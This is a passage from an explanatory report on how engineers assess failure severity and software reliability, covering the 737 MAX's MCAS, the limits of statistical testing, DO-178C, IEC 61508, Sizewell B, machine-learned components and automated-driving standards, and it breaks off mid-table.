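The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later.

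According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's work. Boeing reasoned that pilots would quickly notice the moving stabiliser and could hold the aircraft level. Boeing also expected them to treat continuing movement as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency for which they already had a procedure that includes cutting power to the stabiliser's motor.

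Boeing gave MCAS more authority during development. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, dates the change to March 2016. Until then, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS operate at low speed as well. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator, and Boeing kept it classified as major.

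The simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the faulty sensor that caused it in the accidents. The pilots felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. A faulty sensor would also have set off a stall warning that shakes the column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The pilots in the tests therefore faced a simpler emergency than the accident crews did.

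On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one from take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. All 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, cut power to the motor and landed safely.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew also seems to have cut power to the trim motor, but MCAS had already left the aircraft trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight recorder data show the motor working again about half a minute before impact, consistent with the crew having switched it back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

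### What the lower class allowed

How much a manufacturer has to prove depends on the severity class of the hazard. Boeing had to show that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure pointed out that this class was too low to require redundancy, such as a second sensor. A catastrophic classification would have ruled out the single-sensor design.

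Invented numbers show how much the severity class matters. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 200,000 flight hours. MCAS with one sensor would then misfire at half the rate allowed for a major condition, but 5,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic one. If MCAS compared two sensors and shut down when they disagreed, both would have to fail in the same hour for a misfire, which would happen about once in 40 billion hours if the failures were independent. If 1% of sensor failures also affected the other sensor, both would fail about once in 20 million hours. That is still 50 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic condition, so Boeing would also have had to study shared causes of failure.

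Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. It uses at least two sensors, moves the stabiliser only once per activation and stops when the pilot pulls back on the column.

The major classification also depended on an unstated assumption about how often crews would fail to cope with a false MCAS activation. If a single sensor misled MCAS once in 200,000 hours, crews could fail no more than 1 time in 5,000 for crashes to be as rare as 1 in a billion hours. Investigators documented three flights on which a false reading set off MCAS, and two of them crashed. At that failure rate, the chance of losing at least two flights out of three would have been about 1 in 8 million. Other crews may have dealt with the fault without investigators learning of it, but there would have to be thousands of them to make 1 in 5,000 believable.

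Boeing assumed that crews would respond within about 4 seconds, but it had evidence that a slower response could be catastrophic. In a simulator in November 2012, more than three years before Boeing increased MCAS's authority, a test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. The same failure could therefore be major or catastrophic depending on a few seconds' difference in how quickly the crew responded. Boeing repeated the finding in internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but never gave it to the FAA, and no specific rule required it to.

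A hospital would make a similar assumption if it treated a dosing agent's errors as minor because a nurse approves each change. It would need to know how often nurses miss a wrong dose on a busy ward with other alarms sounding. A trial in which the nurses had nothing else to do would not measure this.

Counting failures can reveal an error in a failure rate, but it does not reveal a wrong severity class in the same way. By January 2013, two venting events in 52,000 hours had shown that Boeing's figure for the battery was wrong. A sensor that failed once in 200,000 hours, however, would have appeared to meet its target until someone questioned the target, and the first sign of the wrong severity class could be a crash.

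### Did Boeing misapply a sound method?

Supporters of severity-based targets can reply that the method was sound and Boeing applied it badly. In the case of the 787, the evidence largely supports them. Boeing chose to follow a draft FAA circular that advised manufacturers to state and justify their assumptions, and to add a safety margin where they could not fully justify a critical one. The NTSB found that Boeing's assessment did not state the assumption that runaway would stay within one cell, and did not justify using a failure rate taken from industrial cells. Industry guidance also suggested designing systems to limit the harm if an assumption proved false. Boeing could have done this before the first 787 entered service, but did it only after the incidents, by enclosing the battery in a steel box with a duct to the outside of the aircraft.

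Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA reviewed the assessment, as did the FAA's own engineers, but none of them noticed the gap. In 2014, a joint FAA and Boeing team still concluded that the 787 had "met its intended safety level". That is hard to reconcile with a battery fire in the first 52,000 hours, unless the team was judging the redesigned aircraft or the aircraft as a whole.

The reply is weaker for the 737 MAX, because part of the error was in the FAA's guidance, so a manufacturer could follow the method and still reach the wrong class. The FAA's flight test guide allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, and Boeing's assumptions were consistent with it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise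 and respond to a failure. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had warned that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted a review that found gaps in what Boeing had told them about MCAS but no breach of the rules.

Boeing's conduct made the error harder to find. In 2013, its staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated activations, a colleague wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim, but did not consider this a safety problem. The international panel found that Boeing had not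 updated some certification documents to cover MCAS's wider range. It believed that if the FAA's engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have ordered a separate analysis, and that this would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' control of the nose. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had only shown poor judgement.

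A more open manufacturer might have avoided the crashes under the same rules. If the FAA had known that one slow pilot response made the failure catastrophic, its engineers would have had good reason to reject the single sensor and the classification of the failure as major. Even then, the classification would have depended on a response time that nobody had validated. Most of the 787's problems came from misapplying the method, but for the 737 MAX the method itself had no reliable way to decide how severe a failure was when the outcome depended on a person. Investigators studied these two aircraft because their systems had failed, so they are not evidence of how often other safety assessments are wrong.

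### What changed after the crashes

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that a failure could set off, in the 737 MAX and any other US-certified airliner for which they had assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions and to require their use.

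Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. Section 115 concerns how manufacturers document their designs. FAA put it into practice in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular that replaced guidance from 1988. It puts more emphasis on clearly documenting failure modes and the time pilots take to respond to them, which addresses the gap that had allowed Boeing to keep its 10-second result to itself. But the circular is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that its aircraft meets the rules.

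The FAA also changed its rules. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September, requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood that two failures will combine into a catastrophe if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. Until then, the FAA could certify an aircraft with a hidden failure that needed only one more failure to cause a catastrophe. This change would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because one faulty sensor was enough to set off MCAS.

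FAA took longer to revise its official guidance in response to the 787. An advisory committee had sent it a proposed update of the 1988 circular in August 2002, and Boeing used that draft for the 787. European regulators adopted the committee's recommendations in 2003, but FAA did not issue a revised circular until August 2024. FAA presented the new circular as its answer to NTSB's 2014 recommendation that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions and data behind their assessments. FAA's list of the recommendations that the 2024 rule addresses includes none of the seven from 2019, one of which was for tested methods of checking how pilots respond.

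## Software whose target cannot be shown by testing

When GS Yuasa estimated how often the 787's battery would fail, it could consult the records of 14,000 similar cells. The developers of a new flight-control program usually have no comparable records. To show by testing alone that the program fails less than once in a billion hours, they would have to run it for at least a billion hours, which would take more than 100,000 years on one computer.

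All software failures are systematic, but engineers can still speak of a failure rate. Butler and Finelli explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The aircraft or plant supplies the program's inputs in an unpredictable order, so errors in the program cause failures at random times, much as wear does in a physical part.

### How long a failure-free test has to be

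If a program fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is

P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, a tester needs a run so long that a program failing at rate λ would get through it only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. This is where the rule applied to the 787's battery cells comes from:

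T ≈ 3 ÷ λ

Showing at 95% confidence that software meets a target of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 342,000 years. At 99% confidence the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6, and the test takes about 525,000 years. The rule also applies to functions that act on demand, with tests counted instead of hours. The table lists the least testing that would support each safety integrity level at 95% confidence.

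| Target | Low demand: tests without a failure | High demand or continuous: time without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 34,000 years |
| Catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | – | 342,000 years |

The last target is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a system with a failure rate of one in a billion per hour still has about a 1 in 10 chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That system is also only one of many on each aircraft.

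Testing many copies at once shortens the wait. Butler and Finelli, who both worked at NASA, considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than the hourly target. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

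A program must also be much more reliable than its target to be likely to pass the test. One that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it must fail about 28 times less often than the target allows.

Testing takes much less time for a program that rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that their example would take 32 years instead of 1.14 million if the program received one input an hour and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second. At one input a month, it would take 16 days. They warned that these estimates may be too optimistic, because slow systems usually need more computing time for each input and someone has to determine whether each answer was right. Flight-control computers handle ten or more inputs a second, so their testing can't be shortened this way.

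All these figures assume that the test resembles real use. Kuball (2024), describing practice at the nuclear operator EDF Energy, listed three conditions. Testers must draw cases at random from a model of how the plant will use the device, called its operational profile. The result of one test must not affect another. Testers must also detect every failure, which requires a trustworthy way of knowing the correct answer, called an oracle.

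### What debugging and prior confidence can add

When a program fails, developers correct the mistake and carry on testing, and the program improves. Reliability growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program from an earlier experiment. The program's chance of failing on any one input had fallen from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. To meet its target, a flight-control system handling ten inputs a second could fail on no more than about 3 inputs in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that rate, and they would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd to cause a failure.

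The waits between failures grow because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini gave data from tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times that average, so each gain in reliability required proportionally more testing. They also cited a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing one of those faults barely changes the failure rate, and every correction may introduce a new fault. To be sure the last correction did no harm, testers must again run the program for a long time without failure.

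A developer may object that nobody approaches a well-made program in complete ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this and used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, the chance that a program survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

P(survives t more hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

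After 1,000 hours without failure, a program has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running for another million. An observer who starts out more confident reaches a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of that starting belief. Anyone who concludes from a 1,000-hour test that a program will probably run for a million hours must have believed something close to that before the test.

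### Why two versions do not multiply the odds

Engineers can build redundancy into software, as they do with a spare pump, by having separate teams write the same program independently. The system then compares the outputs or takes a majority vote among three versions. If two versions each failed on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in a million.

Littlewood and Strigini explained why the failure rates of two versions cannot simply be multiplied, even when the teams that wrote them never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the other version is more likely than usual to fail on it too. Suppose that 1 input in 100 is hard, and that each version fails on 1 in 10 of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If they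 fail independently on the hard inputs, both fail on 1 in 100 of those, or 1 input in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their failure rates.

In general, if θ is the chance that a version fails on a given input, and p is the average of θ over all inputs, then

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The p² term is the result if the versions failed independently. The variance adds to it whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams are completely separated. Teams may also make the same mistake for other reasons, such as an ambiguous specification.

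In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and they failed together so much more often than they would have if their failures were independent that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Others have since confirmed the result. Several versions together were still more reliable than one, but an engineer cannot calculate the improvement by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

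Engineers also cannot measure whether the versions in a very reliable system fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, two versions will fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. Suppose the true rate of joint failures is 1 in 10 million hours, over 300 times higher. A tester who ran the system for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure, and might wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can refute the independence assumption at ordinary levels of reliability but can never confirm it at the levels airliners need.

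### What aircraft and plant standards do instead

Nobody can show by testing that a flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours, so regulators judge how it was made. They approve most airliner software under DO-178C, a standard published by the American standards body RTCA. Engineers give each piece of software a level according to the severity of the worst failure condition it could cause. The level determines how many objectives the developer must satisfy, such as tracing every line of code to a requirement.

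| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives, by the usual count |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

For level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. For level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which takes many more tests. Level A also has the most objectives that require a check by someone other than the developer.

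RTCA's standard does not assign software a failure rate at any level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, published by a British association for safety engineers, the standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of the development process because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. Manufacturers therefore calculate the probability of hardware failures but handle software faults by meeting the standard's objectives. The permitted failure rate is 10,000 times lower for a catastrophic condition (level A) than for a major one (level C), but level A has only nine more objectives. Those objectives are harder to meet, but nobody has shown that they make software 10,000 times safer. If a more severe failure condition is wrongly classed as major, the developer can also write the software to level C.

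IEC 61508 takes a similar approach but keeps numerical reliability targets. It marks techniques as "recommended" or "highly recommended" at each SIL. These include module testing, programming rules, static analysis (examining code without running it) and formal proof (showing mathematically that a design or program has a stated property). At SIL 4, the standard also highly recommends statistical testing, though IEC recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

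A proof could in principle replace centuries of testing, but Littlewood and Strigini saw two obstacles. The proof may contain an error, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. For example, a proof that MCAS on the 737 MAX worked as Boeing intended would not have shown that the design was unsafe.

### Does following the techniques achieve the rate?

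Under the IEC's convention, a team that has followed the methods for a SIL may claim that its software meets that SIL's failure rate. Critics object that no evidence connects the methods to the rate. Redmill (2000) argued in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that the methods rest on judgements about what is reasonable, and that even if a program did achieve the rate, nobody could prove it.

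*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces the problem to the history of integrity levels. HSE introduced them in its guidance on programmable electronics as a substitute for numbers, because engineers thought they could not treat design faults as a matter of probability. IEC 61508 then attached failure rates to the levels, which implied that the techniques for each level would achieve those rates. Bishop, a software safety specialist, stated that this link has no technical basis. He added that larger programs contain more faults. Good commercial practice leaves about 3 faults per 1,000 lines of code, so the same techniques might leave 3 faults in a 1,000-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program.

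Bishop proposed judging software by the number of dangerous faults that remain in it. A fault that causes failures at rate φ has a chance of e^(−φT) of staying hidden through a test of T hours. Its expected contribution to the later failure rate is φ × e^(−φT), which is greatest when φ = 1/T. Faults that cause more failures than this tend to show up in the test, and those that cause fewer do little harm afterwards. If N dangerous faults remain, the failure rate is therefore at most

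λ ≤ N ÷ (e × T)

where e is about 2.72. After 10,000 hours of testing, a program meets the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours only if the expected number of remaining dangerous faults is 0.27 or less. For SIL 4, it has to be 0.0003 or less. The developer must then be about 99.97% sure that the program contains no dangerous fault at all.

Bishop tried the formula on a real project built to SIL 1 practices, with 200,000 lines of new code. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and he estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained after 1,060 hours of final testing. The formula gave an average of at least 2,880 hours between dangerous failures if one remained, or 1,440 if two did, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. These are worst-case figures, and Bishop thought the true ones might be up to ten times better, but that would still miss SIL 1 by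 a factor of three or more. The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which fits the estimate but is far too short to support a SIL 1 claim. It was safe enough in use because other safeguards limited the harm. This is one anonymised project, though Bishop described it as fairly typical.

The case for the standards' approach is partly practical. According to Redmill, the standards include numbers to give different industries a common reference, and in the hope that better measurement would eventually make the numbers testable. He thought following a process increases confidence in software, even though it doesn't prove a failure rate. Bishop also defended part of the scheme, on the grounds that each step up in SIL allows only a tenth as many dangerous faults, which to some degree justifies asking for more rigour. However, nobody knows how much each technique contributes.

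Good development processes may produce more reliable software than their critics can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini mentioned American telephone exchanges, run by complex software, that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year before a large failure in January 1990. But engineers learned this by running very many copies, and an aircraft passenger needs the assurance before the first flight. A method's past success also gives limited assurance. If a development method has produced an adequate program 10 times out of 10, someone who started with no view of how good the method was should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11 in 12, which is far too low for an airliner.

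Engineers still disagree about whether to use probabilities at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reported in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some respected practitioners reject probabilities as an invitation to self-delusion. Others used the 1993 argument to defend the aviation approach, saying that regulators were right not to require a number that nobody can demonstrate. Ladkin (2005) went further and advised engineers to give up claims of extremely low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini replied that anyone who says one set of practices is safer than another is already making a claim about how often accidents happen. They were also astonished that users of IEC 61508 had still not agreed on what following the practices for a SIL entitles them to claim.

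Testing has become cheaper since 1993, and the same two authors thought that fast computers could now simulate very long test runs. Doubts about the simulator and the oracle then become the limit. They also said they had not set a fixed ceiling for all software, because a protection system with a few lines of code differs greatly from a national air traffic control network. Ashmore, of Britain's defence research laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Because standards have to cover every case, they are unlikely to require a figure, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

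### Sizewell B

Engineers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station set a reliability target low enough to test. The station's primary protection system uses software to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. Any two of the system's four channels can trigger a protective action, but a mistake in a program they share could affect all four.

Littlewood and Strigini put the requirement for the station's whole protection system at one failure in 10 million demands. Showing this by testing, at 99% confidence, would take 46 million demands without a failure. British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however well its developers had made it, so the designers needed a second system.

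A minister told Parliament that the computer-based system would protect against all faults, and that a secondary system without computers would protect against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). If the software fails once in 1,000 demands and the secondary system once in 10,000, both would fail on the same demand once in 10 million, provided the failures are independent. Independence is easier to defend here than it would be for two pieces of software, because a programming mistake cannot disable a system that has no program. It is still not guaranteed, because the two systems could share a wrong assumption about how the reactor behaves.

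The software has no backup for rare faults, but it also has fewer chances to fail on them. If the software were the only protection and failed once in 1,000 demands, a fault that arises once a year would lead to an accident every 1,000 years, and one that arises once in 10,000 years would do so every 10 million years. These frequencies are illustrative, but they show why the designers could concentrate the second safeguard on common faults.

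Testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version of the software to support a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence. This was more than the roughly 4,600 failure-free tests the formula requires. A claim of one failure in 10,000 would have required about 46,000. If the reactor needed protection once a year, 5,000 demands would represent 5,000 years of service. Testers could run them in a practical amount of time because each demand is a short, separate event, like the slow inputs in Butler and Finelli's calculation.

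Besides the tests, the evidence included an examination of the program's code after its developers had written it, described in Ward (1993), *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, nuclear inspectors would not allow the software to operate until the station's owner had made an acceptable safety case. Inspectors now expect owners to claim no better than about one failure in 10 demands for a computer-based safety system unless they justify a lower figure, and still regard one in 10,000 as the best that anyone can defend.

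The approach depends on setting modest reliability targets for software, and designers do not always do so. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of a newer reactor proposed for Britain was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, 100 times less often than Sizewell B's. They saw no matching progress in the ability to show that a system meets such a target.

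### Machine-learned components

Developers train a machine-learned component on data instead of writing out its behaviour step by step, which makes it harder to apply the techniques that IEC recommends. An inspector can trace a line of conventional code to the requirement it implements, but usually cannot do this for the millions of numbers inside a neural network. Much of the evidence then has to come from testing, which is least able to show that a component meets the strictest targets.

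The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) said in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that testing alone is unlikely to show that an AI system meets any of the four SILs. That is too broad for low-demand functions at SIL 1, which in principle need only about 30 suitable tests. The claim is correct for functions that act continuously, and for most others, whether it is correct depends on how well the tests represent real use. The IET also pointed out that a component that keeps learning in service does not fit existing standards, because any change requires engineers to reassess and retest the system.

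ISO and IEC published their own guidance, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. As the IET described the guidance, engineers should apply existing safety standards to as much of the system as possible. Where the standards do not fit, they should identify the principles behind the standards and justify another way of satisfying them. If they cannot do that, they should keep the AI away from decisions that affect safety, or put a conventional safeguard or a person between its output and any harm.

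The report offers guidance, not binding requirements. In September 2023, ISO and IEC approved work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn that guidance into preliminary requirements, with publication planned for 2026. IET wrote in 2024 that there was no agreed body of knowledge about what makes a process for assuring AI adequate. Large language models would probably fall into the class of technology for which IEC's draft offers no adequate methods, which leaves engineers with the safeguard or the restriction.

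With the more dangerous drug, the hospital's dosing agent would be allowed to get no more than 1 in 52,000 dose changes wrong. To show this at 95% confidence, it would have to make 156,000 changes in a row without an error. If a pharmacist took two minutes to check each one, the checking would take 5,200 hours, or about three years for one person. An update to the model could change the agent's behaviour, so the hospital would then have to repeat the test or justify relying on the old results.

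Suppose the hospital instead adds a simple conventional program that blocks doses above a patient's safe maximum and misses no more than 1 dangerous dose in 100. The agent can then get up to 1 change in 520 wrong and still meet the target. Showing this takes 1,560 error-free changes, or 52 hours of checking, and the blocking program needs about 300 tests with dangerous doses. This works only if the program catches the agent's actual errors at least as reliably as it catches the test doses. If both take the patient's weight from the same wrong entry in the record, the agent may prescribe an overdose that the program accepts as safe.

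## Automated driving

The hospital can guard its dosing agent with a simple program because every patient has a safe maximum dose, but a driverless car has no equally simple guard. Full braking may save a pedestrian on a street but cause a pile-up on a motorway, so a safeguard would have to judge traffic almost as well as the driving software does. Even so, regulators have let AI systems drive on public roads without anyone at the wheel, and the European Union has published a death rate that manufacturers can use as a target.

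### How carmakers rate a malfunction

Carmakers already had a harm-based scheme for ordinary vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 for road vehicles, in 2011 and revised it in 2018. Engineers take one malfunction in one driving situation and rate three things:

- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that are likely to kill.
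- Exposure is how often the vehicle is in that situation. The highest class, E4, means more than 10% of its operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E2 means less than 1%. E1 covers situations that most drivers meet less than once a year.
- Controllability is the share of drivers or other people on the road who could still prevent the harm. It is C1 if at least 99% could, C2 if 90% to 99% could, and C3 if fewer could.

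The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The table shows the ASIL for S3, and each step down in severity lowers it by one. "None" means that the carmaker's ordinary quality control is enough.

| Exposure | C1: at least 99% can prevent harm | C2: 90% to 99% | C3: fewer than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | None | None | A |
| E2 | None | A | B |
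| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

One step in exposure or controllability changes the chance of harm by roughly a factor of ten and moves the ASIL by one level. Random hardware faults must cause the malfunction less than once in 100 million hours at ASIL D, and less than once in 10 million hours at ASIL C. For software, ISO prescribes development methods that become more demanding with each level, as IEC does for SILs. As with SILs, there are doubts about whether these methods achieve any particular failure rate.

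### Unwanted full braking

Suppose a fault makes a car brake as hard as it can on a motorway with nothing ahead. The car is travelling at 110 km/h, and another is following one second behind, about 31 metres away. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, at 9 metres per second squared, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of about 49 km/h. A lorry would take longer to slow down and would hit harder, so an engineer would probably choose severity class S3. Cars on busy motorways spend far more than 10% of their time with another vehicle close behind, so the exposure class is E4.

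Controllability then determines the level. The driver of the first car may be able to cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator. If trials showed that 95% of such incidents ended without harm because one of the two drivers reacted in time, the rating would be C2 and the level ASIL C. Without a driver in the first car, only the driver behind can prevent the collision. If fewer than 90% manage it, the same fault and crash are rated C3 and the level rises to ASIL D.

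A carmaker can lower the required safety integrity level by limiting what a fault can do. If a separate circuit ends automatic braking after half a second, a false activation slows the car by only about 16 km/h, and most drivers behind could cope. This works for a driver-assistance feature because the driver can finish the braking when the danger is real. A driverless car must be able to brake fully for a pedestrian, so its designers cannot cap the braking.

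Controllability ratings rely on predicting how people will react to a fault, which was also the weakness in Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within about four seconds. ISO asks engineers to state the share of people who would cope, so others can challenge the assumption. But that share can be 95% or 85% depending on whether the people in a trial expected the fault.

### When nobody can take over

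The best-known scale of driving automation is in J3016, a document from the engineering association SAE International. It sorts driving features by how the person and the system divide the work.

| SAE level | Who drives | Who responds when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person, sometimes with warnings or momentary help | The person |
| 1 and 2 | The person supervises while the system steers, controls speed, or both | The person, at once |
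| 3 | The system, in limited conditions | The person, after a request from the system |
| 4 | The system, in limited conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

None of the SAE levels specifies a failure rate, because they classify what the manufacturer designed the system to do, not how well it does it. Frequent crashes would therefore not change a car's level. A shuttle that crosses a campus at 15 km/h and a lorry on a motorway can both be Level 4, though a failure of the lorry could kill far more people.

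The SAE level affects the ASIL because it determines whether engineers can rely on a driver to take over. Suppose a system that keeps the car in its lane shuts down on a bend. At Level 2, the driver should be watching the road, and if at least 99% would steer in time, an S3 and E4 hazard needs only ASIL B. At Level 4, nobody is ready to steer, so the same shutdown is rated C3 and needs ASIL D.

A Level 2 system can hand control back to the driver when it detects a fault, but a driverless car cannot safely switch off. It has to keep steering and braking until it has stopped somewhere safe. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, requires them to stop by themselves if a failure prevents them from driving. Designers therefore have to give the car spare steering, braking, power and computing. If a fault disables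 both the main system and the spare, nobody is there to intervene.

### Harm without any fault

ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctions, but a driving system can also kill someone while every part works as designed. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings. The safety driver, who could have braked, was not watching the road.

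No component had failed, so a calculation of component failure rates would not have included this death. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers such cases. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024), guidance from the European Commission's research service, divides them into two types. In one, as at Uber, the designers specify the wrong behaviour or do not foresee a situation. In the other, the specification is right but the equipment cannot meet it in some conditions, for example when a camera faces a low sun.

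ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system would behave dangerously in them. Engineers try to make the known dangerous scenarios safe, and search for unknown ones by driving, simulating and studying accidents. They can never finish the search, so they also need a rule for how much remaining risk is acceptable. ISO lets the manufacturer choose that rule.

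The European Commission defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. It defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from harm that occurs without a fault, including harm from fog, missed detections and foreseeable mistakes by other road users. It considers a risk unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle providing a comparable service in the same conditions.

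### The EU's 1 in 10 million

The Commission leaves manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, but suggests in a footnote that 1 death per 10 million hours of operation could be considered for bringing automated vehicles to market. It based this figure on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that its vehicle adds no unreasonable risk.

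The figure is a limit on deaths from all causes, including other drivers' mistakes. It is 100 times higher than the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition in an airliner. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each ran for 5,000 hours a year and only just met the limit would be involved in about five deaths a year. A passenger who rode for an hour a day and bore the whole risk alone would have a 1 in 27,000 chance of dying each year. That is below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public but far above the 1 in a million it regards as broadly acceptable.

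Neither the Commission nor Ciuffo and colleagues show how the accident data led to the EU's figure. Some of the preparatory work came from a French government study of accident records, which Lanaud (2022) describes in *Safety validation of automated road transport systems*. Lanaud gives death rates per kilometre but does not convert them to hourly rates, because the conversion depends heavily on vehicle speed. The table gives hourly rates based on assumed average speeds, for comparison with the EU's figure.

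| French roads and vehicles | Deaths per billion km | Assumed speed | Deaths per 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways, all vehicles | 1.15 | 100 km/h | 1.2 |
| National roads, all vehicles | 5.71 | 70 km/h | 4.0 |
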